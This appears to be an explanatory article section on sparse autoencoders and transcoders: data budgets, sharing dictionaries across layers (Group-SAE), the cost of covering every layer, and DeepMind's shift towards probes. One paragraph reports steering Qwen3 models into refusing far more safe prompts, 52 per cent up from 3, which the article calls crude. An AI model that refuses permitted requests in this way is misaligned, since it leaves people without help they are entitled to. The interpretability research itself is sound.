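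Dictionaries trained on little text look nearly as good, on some measures, as those trained on far more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries with 64K latents for Qwen3-8B, trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. In one setting, a hundred times more data raised the share of the model's predictive performance that survives reconstruction only from 98.4 to 98.9 per cent. The automated interpretability score rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and accuracy at detecting a property with a single latent fell slightly.

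The same work warns that good scores of this kind don't guarantee reproducible features. Average scores are also a poor guide to how well a dictionary captures rare concepts. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear about five times in a 50-million-token run (calculated), probably too few for a dictionary to learn it. Small budgets therefore seem reasonable for studying common behaviours, but risky when the behaviour is rare.

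### One dictionary for several layers

A team can let neighbouring layers share a dictionary instead of skipping layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the activations after layer 10 and layer 11 are often similar. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) use this similarity in *Group-SAE* to train one SAE per group of layers rather than one per layer.

They form the groups in these steps:

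1. Run the model on 10 million tokens and measure the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers.
2. Start with each layer as its own group, and repeatedly merge the two groups that are closest. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between any layer in one and any layer in the other.
3. For each possible number of groups, G, take the largest distance within each group and average these over the groups.
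4. Choose the smallest G for which this average stays below 0.2.

The threshold comes from the paper's own experiments, where quality fell faster above about 0.2. Each group's SAE trains on 1 billion tokens, as many as an ordinary SAE, and each activation comes from a randomly chosen layer in the group. In a group of two layers, each therefore supplies only about half a billion activations.

If A is the compute for producing the activations and C is the compute for training one dictionary, the saving for a model with L layers is:

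saving = 1 − (A + G × C) / (A + L × C)

Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on the residual stream of three Pythia models, a family of small open models, with an expansion factor of 16. They compared it with the simpler approach of spending the same compute on a smaller SAE at every layer. In the table, error is the share of variance the reconstruction leaves unexplained, and loss is the relative rise in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

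| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Error, grouped | Error, smaller SAEs | Loss, grouped | Loss, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 18.2% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 8.1% |

Full-size SAEs at every layer were somewhat better than either. Grouping raised the error by about 1.5 percentage points and the loss figure by about 0.6. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed. Halving the number of dictionaries also halves the number of latents to label, which may save more money than the reduction in training.

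The published savings are probably a little overstated. Ghilardi and colleagues leave the last layer out of the groups because its activations behave differently and need their own SAE, but the totals seem to include only the groups. Adding that SAE lowers the savings to about 35, 50 and 48 per cent (calculated).

How the layers are grouped also matters less than whether they are grouped at all. Cutting them into equal blocks still gave a loss figure 15 to 27 per cent lower than using smaller SAEs, and on Pythia 160M the figure was better than with groups chosen by measurement. The error, however, was about the same as with smaller SAEs.

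The largest model in these tests has about a billion weights, and the tests don't cover MLP outputs, attention outputs or circuit analysis. The omitted outputs matter because an MLP's output is what one layer adds, so there is less reason to expect it to resemble the MLP output of a neighbouring layer.

### Is full coverage worth its price?

The main reason to cover every layer is to study circuits. McDougall and colleagues want to study behaviour that develops over many layers, such as jailbreaks and chains of thought that don't reflect the model's real reasoning. Covering every layer needn't take much compute, since training narrow transcoders for the whole of Gemma 3 27B takes about 0.01 per cent of the compute used to pretrain it.

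In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski question whether circuit analysis needs trained dictionaries at all. An MLP already has its own units, the neurons in its hidden layer. Across 13 public transcoders, they found that many latents were close copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies accounted for about half of all latent activity. They also replaced each MLP with its most active neurons and one small trained correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP output less accurately.

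Transcoders still do some things that neurons can't. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent responded to its phrase 76 per cent of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents when they fire strongly, but harder to interpret over their whole range. The close copies are also rare in early layers. A team might therefore roughly halve the compute by training transcoders for the first half of the model and using neurons in the second, but this would need testing.

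The other argument for a full suite is that one team can train it and many can use it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, for example, relies mostly on transcoders that other teams published. Training the full suite for Gemma 3 27B takes about 74 times as much compute as training the 16 residual-stream dictionaries at four layers (calculated). If 74 groups would otherwise each have trained that small set, training the full suite once would take about the same compute in total. Fewer groups would be enough if some of them needed more dictionaries to study circuits.

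But those groups all have to be working on the same model, and a suite loses value when researchers move to a newer one. Google DeepMind cites the more advanced model family as one reason for making the second Gemma Scope.

Many uses need only one layer. He, Wang and colleagues made two Qwen3 models refuse more requests by strengthening a single latent at one layer in each. They found the right layer without any dictionaries, by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at each layer. A team that works this way can choose the layer first and train one dictionary there. (The result was crude: the 4B model refused 95 per cent of the unsafe prompts in one test, up from 69, but it also refused 52 per cent of the safe ones, up from 3.)

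Choosing a single layer works only if the team knows what behaviour it is looking for and has examples of it. A team searching for unexpected behaviour doesn't know which layer to choose, so it is probably better to train on a few layers spread through the model.

DeepMind's interpretability team is giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for the moment, because of parallel work and the results that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe in a post. They tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differ from the training examples, and the SAEs did worse than linear probes, which they call "really good and cheap". A linear probe is a single direction in the activation space, learned from labelled examples. A 256K dictionary has about half a million times as many weights as the probe (calculated).

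The Google DeepMind team later made this a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only when those fail. The tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) independently support this approach. SAEs first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs got similar results.

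These results give more reason to doubt dictionaries in general than to prefer four layers to sixty. They also concern tasks that already have labels, whereas a dictionary needs none and can find features that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere. DeepMind's team still released Gemma Scope 2 after lowering the priority of SAE research, in the hope that others would find it useful. McDougall and colleagues remain interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange model behaviour, but are less excited about new SAE designs.

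A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to judging research by its expected uses, because the people behind the most important breakthroughs could hardly have predicted what they would lead to. This is a fair defence of curiosity-driven work on model internals, but it is a weaker argument for training a full suite of dictionaries on a large model. With narrow dictionaries at every layer of a small model, researchers can study most of the same questions for a few hundred dollars.
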